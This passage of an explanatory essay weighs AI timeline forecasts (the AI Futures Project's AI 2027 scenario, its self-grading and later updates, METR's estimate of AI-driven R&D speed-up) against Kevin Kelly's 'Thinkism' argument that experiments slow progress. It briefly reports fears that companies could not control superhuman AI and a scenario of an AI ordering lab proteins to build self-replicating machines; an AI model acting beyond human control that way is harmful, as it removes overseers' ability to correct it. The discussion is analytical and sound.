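The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo, has made the best-known recent forecasts. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It included many figures that people could check along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events that the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

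The group has since moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo had estimated that in late 2029 a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved that estimate to mid-2028. By August he saw an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is the group's term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI.

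In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level close to superhuman AI as defined here.

Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings,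 the most aggressive. They wrote that the model had been wrong and listed possible reasons, which is close to the honesty about evidence that Feynman asked for.

This behaviour looks much more like forecasting than like faith. The group named its measures, published a poor mark for its own scenario and has been willing to move its dates in both directions. Its members also don't want such an AI to arrive soon. The islanders performed rituals to bring the ship, whereas Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause because they don't think companies could control the AI. Kelly's law about wishful thinking therefore does not fit them, although fear can distort a forecast as badly as hope, and many prophets have predicted disaster.

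Their new dates may still be wrong. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also tried other methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One method extends a graph that Anthropic published, another relies on people's own reports of how much AI helps them, and the earliest date comes from adjusting the old model to fit METR's estimate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace every programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

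An advantage of this forecast over Simon's is that it will soon be easy to check. If companies have not slowed down and still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the outcome they called likely.

### Thinkism

Kelly has another argument, which would matter even if these forecasters were right. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), he imagined that the world recognises its first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045. That date is the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to live long enough for such a machine to defeat death. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

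Kelly was replying to a scenario in which the AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to several laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building other machines. He objected that intelligence is not the same as work. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, he argued, because the papers do not contain enough data, and getting more would require experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Similarly, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

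Progress on predicting protein shapes gives Kelly some support. AlphaFold already does much of what the scenario's AI had to do, at least for natural proteins. But it learned from shapes that scientists had spent decades measuring in laboratories, and it did not lead to a machine that builds other machines within two days, as in the scenario. AlphaFold is not superhuman AI, so this is only weak evidence of how a much more capable system would fare.

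*Think Twice* (2013), an essay answering Kelly, argues that a superhuman AI could get experimental results much sooner than people do by running experiments faster, running many at once, making them smaller and choosing better ones. One laboratory robot already tested 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay adds that progress is sometimes limited by a lack of ideas. The ancient Egyptians and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but apparently nobody thought of it.

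Each side is partly right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a team takes two years to design a drug and eight years to test it on patients. If an AI designed the drug in an afternoon, the project would still take eight years. Now suppose only one drug in ten works and the team tests them one after another. It will need ten tests on average, or eighty years. If an AI chose drugs well enough that half of them worked, the team would need only two tests on average, or sixteen years. Better choices can therefore save decades even though each test still takes eight years. But the total can't fall below the length of one test, which might be much longer for a treatment against ageing.

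### When ideas outrun the tests

If AI makes the early stages of research easier, delays will tend to move to later stages such as testing. The list of untested ideas can then grow even while science speeds up. For example, a laboratory that tests twice as many ideas as before will still build up a backlog if it has three times as many to test.

Organisations also take time to change. Kelly estimated that companies would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already had. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade patients to trust the results.

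None of this is a reason to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive. Kelly himself wrote in *Thinkism* that an intelligence beyond ours might very well emerge "on or long before 2045". He argues that its benefits would take a long time to follow. Someone who expects superhuman AI next year and its benefits over the following fifty years can accept everything Kelly says about cells and colliders.

Thinkism could still affect the date, because AI research needs experiments too. Most are training runs, which don't involve waiting for cells to grow but do need chips, and a large run can take months. The AI that beat human experts in *TasteVal* did so by getting more out of each hour of computing, which is one of the methods *Think Twice* recommends. If further progress requires runs that good judgment can't make smaller, even a very clever AI researcher will have to wait for someone to build more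 data centres.
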